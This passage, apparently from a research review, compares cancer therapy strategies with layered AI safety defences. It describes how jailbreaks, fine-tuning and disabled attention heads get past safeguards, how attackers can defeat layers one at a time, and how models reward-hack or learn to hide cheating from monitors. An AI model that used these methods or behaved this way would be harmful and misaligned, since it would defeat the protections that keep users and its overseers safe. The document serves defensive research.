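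A trial of 168 patients should be able to detect a difference as large as the one in Florida, but it could miss a modest one. Because patients and doctors know which treatment each patient is getting, survival will be more convincing than any outcome that depends on a doctor's judgement.

### Fixed breaks in melanoma

Randomised trials of treatment breaks in melanoma have been discouraging. The idea came from experiments in which melanoma cells that had become resistant to a BRAF inhibitor grew poorly without it. In mice, a schedule of four weeks on the drug and two weeks off controlled tumours for seven months, whereas tumours treated continuously became resistant after two months.

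*Continuous versus intermittent BRAF and MEK inhibition in patients with BRAF-mutated melanoma* (Algazi, Othus and colleagues, 2020) tested breaks in treatment during a trial called SWOG S1320. All the patients first took the drugs dabrafenib and trametinib for eight weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned the 206 patients whose cancer hadn't progressed either to continuous treatment or to repeated cycles of five weeks on and three weeks off.

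The median time to progression or death was 9.0 months with continuous treatment and 5.5 months with intermittent treatment. The difference was significant at the trial's preset threshold of 0.2 but not at the usual 0.05 (p = 0.064). Median survival was 29.2 months in both groups. Twelve patients left the intermittent schedule because an unscheduled scan during a break showed progression, and nobody checked whether their tumours would shrink again once treatment resumed. This could have made intermittent treatment look somewhat worse than it was.

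A smaller Spanish trial had a similar result. Gonzalez-Cao, Mayo de las Casas and colleagues (2021), in *Intermittent BRAF inhibition in advanced BRAF mutated melanoma*, assigned 70 patients to continuous or intermittent treatment with two similar drugs. The medians were 16.2 months with continuous treatment and 6.9 months with intermittent treatment (p = 0.079). Algazi and colleagues had suggested that trametinib might stay in the body too long for a break to have its full effect, but breaks didn't help in the Spanish trial either, even though its drugs leave the body sooner.

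These trials tested fixed schedules rather than adaptive therapy. Breaks lasted three weeks regardless of how fast a patient's tumour was growing. Both trials began with two or three months of continuous treatment, which shrank most tumours and may have left too few sensitive cells to compete with resistant ones. Valcz and colleagues report that in mice with melanoma, adaptive schedules worked better than either continuous treatment or fixed breaks.

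However, mouse experiments had also supported the fixed treatment breaks that later failed in patients. The melanoma trials show that stopping an effective drug can let the cancer progress sooner, though they don't refute adaptive therapy. They also give less reason to assume that resistant cells in patients will decline whenever treatment stops.

### When the strategy makes sense

Adaptive therapy makes sense only if a cure is unrealistic. If the strongest treatment can eliminate every cancer cell, stopping early gives up the chance of a cure. R-CHOP can cure many lymphoma patients, for example, so adaptive therapy would be a bad choice for them.

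Some tumours might be easier to eradicate than the competition model implies. Cancer cells may help one another survive, so a very small population may grow slowly or die out. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. When Adler added a strong Allee effect to models of adaptive therapy, aggressive treatment could prevent regrowth, while adaptive therapy did nearly as badly as no treatment. Laboratory experiments suggest the effect exists, but nobody knows how strong it is in patients.

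Sensitive cells must also be numerous enough, and close enough to the resistant ones, to hold them back. In a tumour that grows mainly at its edge, sensitive cells can trap resistant ones in the interior, but not those already at the edge. Some cancer cells help neighbouring types grow instead of competing with them.

The competition model also assumes that sensitive cells stay sensitive. If a drug makes many of them switch to a resistant state, treatment leaves fewer of the competitors that adaptive therapy relies on. Valcz and colleagues describe cells passing drug pumps to one another in small packets, which could have the same effect. A treatment break might reverse some of these changes, so this kind of resistance doesn't always rule out a pause, but it makes the best timing much harder to predict.

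Doctors also need a reliable, frequent measure of how much cancer there is. PSA is cheap and needs only a blood sample, but hormone levels affect how much of it each cell makes, so a fall in PSA may overstate how many cells have died. Many cancers have no comparable marker. *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic* (Soboleva, Grossmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that doctors often scan patients only every three months, which could be too infrequent to stop a drug in time. Under standard rules, doctors also end a treatment once a tumour has grown more than 20% from its smallest size, whereas adaptive therapy deliberately lets it grow back further.

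Finally, the patient must be able to live safely with the tumour that remains. Soboleva and colleagues warn that a larger tumour may acquire more mutations, spread or cause severe symptoms. The prostate trials reduced this risk by choosing patients carefully. ANZadapt is for men with few or no symptoms, and the trial at the earlier stage excluded anyone with cancer in the liver or brain. Letting a tumour that presses on a vital organ return to its original size could be dangerous, even if that delayed resistance.

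## Layering safety interventions and testing the cancer comparison

Combination therapy works best when no single change in a cancer cell protects it from every drug. Developers of language models also combine safety measures, for example by using refusal training together with filters that screen prompts and answers. How much each extra layer helps depends largely on whether one weakness can defeat several layers at once.

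### How often two layers fail together

Suppose a harmful request succeeds only if two layers both fail on it. If layer 1 fails on a share p₁ of requests and layer 2 on a share p₂, then the share that gets past both, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set out, is

p₁p₂ + r √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

where r is the correlation between the two layers' failures. Two layers that each fail 10% of the time fail together on 1% of requests if r is 0, and on 5.5% if r is 0.5.

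A shared failure can produce a correlation of about that size. If 5% of requests defeat both layers, and each layer fails independently on about 5.3% of the rest, then each layer fails on 10% of requests overall and both fail on about 5.3%. A third layer with the same weakness would reduce the joint failure rate only to 5.0%, while one whose failures were unrelated to the others would reduce it to about 0.5%. Cross-resistance has the same effect in the tumour arithmetic, where one mutation that protects against both drugs accounts for nearly all the surviving cells.

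The formula applies to a fixed set of requests that reach both layers unchanged. Real layers often run in sequence, and one may alter the text that reaches the next. Attackers also look for requests that get past every layer, so their success rate can be much higher than the average for ordinary harmful requests.

### Shared failures among training methods

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions under which they might fail. They judged that RL from human feedback could fail under five of them: sudden or extreme gains in capability, deception that emerges early in training, emergent misalignment, tasks that are as hard to judge as to perform, and dangerous generalisation from training examples. RL from AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, could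 fail under the same five, and also if AIs colluded. These three methods are the easiest to add to current training, so a developer could use all of them and still have little protection against the failures they share.

A more complementary pair of methods is debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and editing a model's internal activations. Dung and Mai judged at least one of the two to be safe for every condition except dangerous generalisation. Whether the two methods work together in practice is unknown.

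This analysis rests on judgement, and a list of shared weaknesses doesn't show how often two methods would fail together. Some of the classifications are also inconsistent. The text describes iterated amplification, in which a person splits tasks into parts for weaker AIs, as possibly prone to deception and collusion, but the summary table marks it as safe from both.

### Rules and AI judges

Failures are easier to count in the checks placed around a model. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on actions an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The table shows how often the checks missed the 560 actions they should have blocked.

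| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

These figures give a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges. Using judges from different companies did not clearly help. Part of the correlation arises because some actions are hard for any judge to recognise as dangerous. Estimates of that part ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

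A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions passed to a human reviewer as missed, but they caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through. This is much like adding a second drug that works only in patients who already respond to the first.

Only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge, too few to establish that their failures are independent. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for. No attacker adapted to the checks, although someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

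### Seven layers against an attacker

Alotaibi and Ahmed did test adaptive attacks, using an automated search that wrote fluent jailbreaks and adjusted them to the defence in place. They put seven layers of defence around Vicuna 7B, an open chat model with weak safety training, and tested 100 harmful requests. They also counted how many of 100 harmless requests went unanswered.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
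|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The six other layers together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 83% |

The guard model, a separate network that classifies prompts and answers, provided nearly all the security. Adding six more safety layers made no clear difference to security but more than tripled the refusals of harmless requests. Similarly, a seven-drug combination for lymphoma did no better than the four-drug combination CHOP.

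Testing each layer separately made the combined layers look more effective than they were. Based on the requests that got past each of the six weaker layers alone, the researchers would have expected 47% of attacks to succeed against all six together, but they measured 57%. The full set also refused 23 harmless requests that no layer refused by itself. Two of the layers change what the model reads, and together they seem to cause refusals that neither causes alone.

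Even the guard model's result depended on the attacker. When another language model rewrote the jailbreaks after each failure, 19% of attacks got past the guard model, using a thirtieth of the search effort.

A high correlation between two layers doesn't by itself show that they have the same flaw. Among pairs of layers that didn't include the guard model, the correlation ran from 0.49 to 0.65. But two separate runs of the attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62, because Vicuna answers some harmful requests much more readily than others.

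The idea of independent drug action fits some of these layers well. One filter blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. It stopped every prompt that ended in a machine-generated string but none of the fluent jailbreaks. A layer like that is useful mainly because the developer doesn't know which attack to expect, just as doctors often don't know which drug will suit a patient.

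The same result resembles collateral sensitivity. Adding the odd string raised the success rate on the undefended model from 7% to 32%, but the change that helped the prompt get past the model's refusals also made it easier for the filter to detect. An attacker can avoid this trade-off by switching to fluent text.

### Layered Unlearning

Layers can also be built into a model's weights. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspected that unlearning usually adds one shared mechanism that suppresses all the forbidden facts, so that relearning a few of them removes the mechanism and restores the rest. To create several mechanisms, they divided the facts into three groups, A, B and C, and had the model unlearn them in stages.

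1. Unlearn A, while training the model to keep B, C and its general knowledge.
2. Unlearn A and B, while keeping C and general knowledge.
3. Unlearn all three groups, while keeping only general knowledge.

The first stage has to suppress A through a mechanism specific to A, because B and C resemble it and have to stay. The second stage may add a mechanism that covers A and B, and the third may add one that covers all three. If an attacker then retrains the model on B, the second and third mechanisms should fail, but the first should still suppress A.

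The researchers first tried this with two groups in a toy task, where a simple classifier labelled points on a plane. Relearning B restored accuracy on A to 0.93 after ordinary unlearning, but only to 0.30 after layered unlearning. The protection worked in only one direction, since relearning A restored accuracy on B to 0.96 with layering and 0.93 without. In another toy task, predicting sequences of three tokens, layering gave some protection in both directions.

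They then applied the method to Zephyr 7B and the WMDP questions on hazardous subjects, using RMU at each stage. The table shows accuracy on one group after retraining on another. Guessing would give 25%.

| Retrained on → tested on | Questions, ordinary | Questions, layered | Raw text, ordinary | Raw text, layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| C → A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
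| A → B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A → C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

Layering protected A well when the attacker retrained the model on questions from the other groups. It gave much less protection when the attacker used raw text about the subject, which is probably easier to find than a set of test questions. Anyone with material from A could still recover much of the rest. Using SimNPO instead of RMU made the protection more even across groups.

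The pattern of recovery fits the idea that several mechanisms are involved, but Qian and colleagues did not isolate them inside the language model. Layering also needs more computing and careful tuning at each stage, and the groups become harder to keep apart as their number grows. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, extending the idea to alignment by first training a model to be harmless but unhelpful, then making it helpful while keeping it harmless.

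### Spreading refusal over more of the network

Another way to avoid a single point of failure is to make more of the network contribute to refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked attention heads by how strongly their output lay along the refusal direction. Switching off the top 50 of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads was enough to make the model explain how to poison someone's food. Successful jailbreaks also weakened the signal from the most important heads.

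The researchers fine-tuned four chat models on the models' own answers to 256 harmful instructions, to spread refusal across more heads. During this training, each head had a 50% chance of being off, so the model had to learn to refuse with many different sets of heads. They left all the heads on for the harmless examples to protect the model's other abilities.

Before this training, four kinds of automated jailbreak got harmful answers 38% to 100% of the time. Afterwards, three of the models gave harmful answers at most 2% of the time. The fourth, Qwen2 7B, still gave them 21% of the time under one attack. The models kept most of their general abilities, and their refusal rates on harmless requests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. However, Llama 2 already refused 79% of the difficult harmless requests in that test.

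The main comparison was with the original models, so it doesn't separate the effect of switching off heads from that of the additional safety training. Redundant heads can also fail for the same reason. If they all rely on the model recognising a request as harmful, a disguise that prevents this could defeat them together. Blocking more features, as in BLOCK-EM, may have the same weakness. Blocking two sets of features there only partly restored the protection.

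### Leaving the knowledge out

All these methods are meant to contain something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the model from learning it at all. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats. A keyword search, which takes little compute, flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped all of these, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In another version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents, and the researchers kept those it classified as harmless.

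The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training and had no visible effect on unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. Earlier safeguards added after pre-training had generally failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid one of these, circuit breaking, but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged.

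Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its activations when processing harmful text, and it still helped when combined with filtering. A filtered model could answer questions about a dangerous subject if the prompt included a passage with the answer, but a filtered model with circuit breaking mostly could not. The combination also resisted prompts with worked examples, and attacks that directly disturbed the activations, better than either method alone.

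No model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the relevant passage. Presumably the fine-tuning disabled circuit breaking and the passage supplied the missing knowledge. The equivalent in cancer is a cell with two separate resistance mutations. An attacker can beat two safeguards that share no weakness, but this takes more work than exploiting a shared one.

Adding another layer didn't always help. The researchers also mixed false information about biological threats into the training data, expecting this to make the truth harder to learn, but it gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

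Filtering has limits as a general remedy. The tests used small models and mostly multiple-choice questions, and an attacker with more or better data might succeed. The researchers think filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity, since models trained on data filtered for toxic text weren't consistently safer. That leaves out much of the behaviour that comes back after safety training, because a model doesn't need a rare set of documents to cheat on a test or give malicious advice.

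### When order and timing matter

Giving two targeted cancer drugs one after the other lets cells resistant to the first multiply before the second is given. For language models, how much timing matters should depend on whether the remaining routes to the unwanted behaviour get stronger between interventions.

The cancer lesson doesn't apply to Layered Unlearning, because training never rewarded the forgotten facts between stages. Unlearning in sequence therefore didn't have that drawback. It even helped, because unlearning everything at once seems to have produced a single shared mechanism that relearning could remove.

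Reinforcement learning is closer to the cancer case. In the coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues, closing two exploits while still rewarding cheating made the model use the third more often. A developer who patches exploits one at a time may therefore increase the model's use of the next one before finding it. Closing all the known exploits together should reduce that risk, though the researchers did not compare the two approaches. Removing the reward for cheating altogether worked better than any partial patch, but doctors have no equivalent for cancer.

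Attackers can also defeat layers one at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite McKenzie and colleagues, who broke through a series of safeguards this way. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets past each of two independent layers. An attacker who can't tell which layer blocked an attempt needs about a million attempts on average. If the attacker can tell, and can combine a trick that beats the first layer with one that beats the second, about 2,000 may be enough. It would therefore make sense to give the same refusal whichever layer blocked the attempt.

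Dung and Mai recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change. Treating a tumour this way would risk repeating the mistake of sequential treatment. The risk is smaller for a developer, who, unlike a doctor, can return to a copy saved before the problem appeared and apply both the original and reserve methods from there.

### Could tolerating some misbehaviour help?

Adaptive therapy relies on treatment-sensitive cancer cells competing with resistant ones, and it had promising results in non-randomised studies of prostate cancer. Nobody seems to have tested this idea on a language model, so any judgement about it has to be inferred from experiments done for other purposes.

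*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) makes the nearest published comparison, drawing on bacterial colonies, antibiotic resistance and human societies for ideas about how populations of AI agents might evolve. But unlike separate organisms, routes inside one model don't divide, and they neither grow nor shrink when training stops. For the adaptive lesson to apply, something else would have to take the place of competition, a route that escapes suppression would need some disadvantage when the suppression is lifted, and the developer would need a reliable measure of how much misbehaviour remains.

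**Training pressure.** Reinforcement learning does create a kind of competition, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. In a simplified model of it, the share pᵢ of answers that use strategy i changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)

where Rᵢ is that strategy's reward and R̄ is the average reward over all answers. Chassang uses an equation of this type for populations of agents. Suppose 60% of answers use exploit A and 1% use exploit B, both with a reward of 1, and the rest are honest attempts that earn 0.5 on average. The average reward is 0.805, so B grows at a relative rate of 0.195. If the developer blocks only A, the average drops to 0.205 and B grows about four times as fast. That is very like competitive release.

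Leaving exploit A open would slow exploit B's growth. If B also earned slightly less reward than A, say 0.9, the equivalent of a cost of resistance in cancer, it would eventually shrink as A took over. But by then the model would be cheating on nearly every task, and an exploit that is harder to detect may not earn less. Since a developer can change the reward or go back to an earlier copy of the model, tolerating A would be a poor choice in most cases.

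A more limited kind of tolerance may already be useful. Inoculation prompts and inoculation adapters resemble adaptive therapy in that they absorb the training pressure, but the developer plans to remove them, whereas an oncologist needs the drug-sensitive cells to survive.

Developers may also have reason not to penalise everything a monitor finds. If penalties on a model's visible reasoning teach it to hide its intention to cheat, the developer loses a useful warning. Leaving that reasoning unpenalised preserves a marker of the problem, similar to PSA in prostate cancer, and the developer can still act against the cheating itself.

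The case for pausing is weaker when later fine-tuning is unrelated to the behaviour. Such training rewards neither the suppressed route nor its alternatives, so allowing one would do little to hold back another. Resistance isn't reliably a disadvantage either. In He and colleagues' experiments, the same unrelated training weakened one suppressed fault and revived another. Adding safety examples to later training, as Pham and colleagues did, has better support, and is closer to continuous low-dose treatment than to a treatment break.

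A developer could measure misbehaviour after every stage, far more often than doctors can scan a patient, but the test may miss some routes, as standard questions often miss conditional misalignment. Timing the interventions would also be difficult. In *Conditional Success of Adaptive Therapy* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the success of simulated cancer treatment depended on the threshold for pausing treatment, and the time to progression could jump as that threshold changed. Nobody has a comparable model for setting such a threshold in a language model.

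Human attackers adapt, and a jailbreak that avoids several layers may take more effort or produce worse answers than a simple one. If a simple jailbreak works, some attackers will have less reason to look for another. But attackers don't compete as tumour cells do. One person using a jailbreak doesn't stop others from using it, and people can keep a difficult method in reserve. Leaving a dangerous jailbreak open would also allow harm. A company might leave a harmless one open to detect who tries it, but that benefit wouldn't depend on competition between jailbreaks.

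The cancer comparison may work better for populations of whole models or agents. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated models that pass on "beliefs" according to how well they do on an alignment test. In one simulation, 10% of the available beliefs were designed to score well but do harm. By the end, these deceptive beliefs made up about 32% of the beliefs in the population. Only a combination of improving evaluators, changing tests and random mutation clearly reduced deception while keeping test scores up. This supports combining measures and not relying on a single marker, though the evidence comes only from a toy model.

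In Chassang's simulation, agents controlled by a language model trade with one another and decide how much of their output to give to humans. Agents that give more have less to expand with, so selfish agents tend to take over. Agents that refused to trade with selfish ones delayed this but eventually lost. Agents did better for longer if they shared their output and refused these trades only while they were in a large enough majority. They adjusted their response to the state of the population, as an oncologist does in adaptive therapy. They could do so only because selection acted on whole agents that competed to expand.
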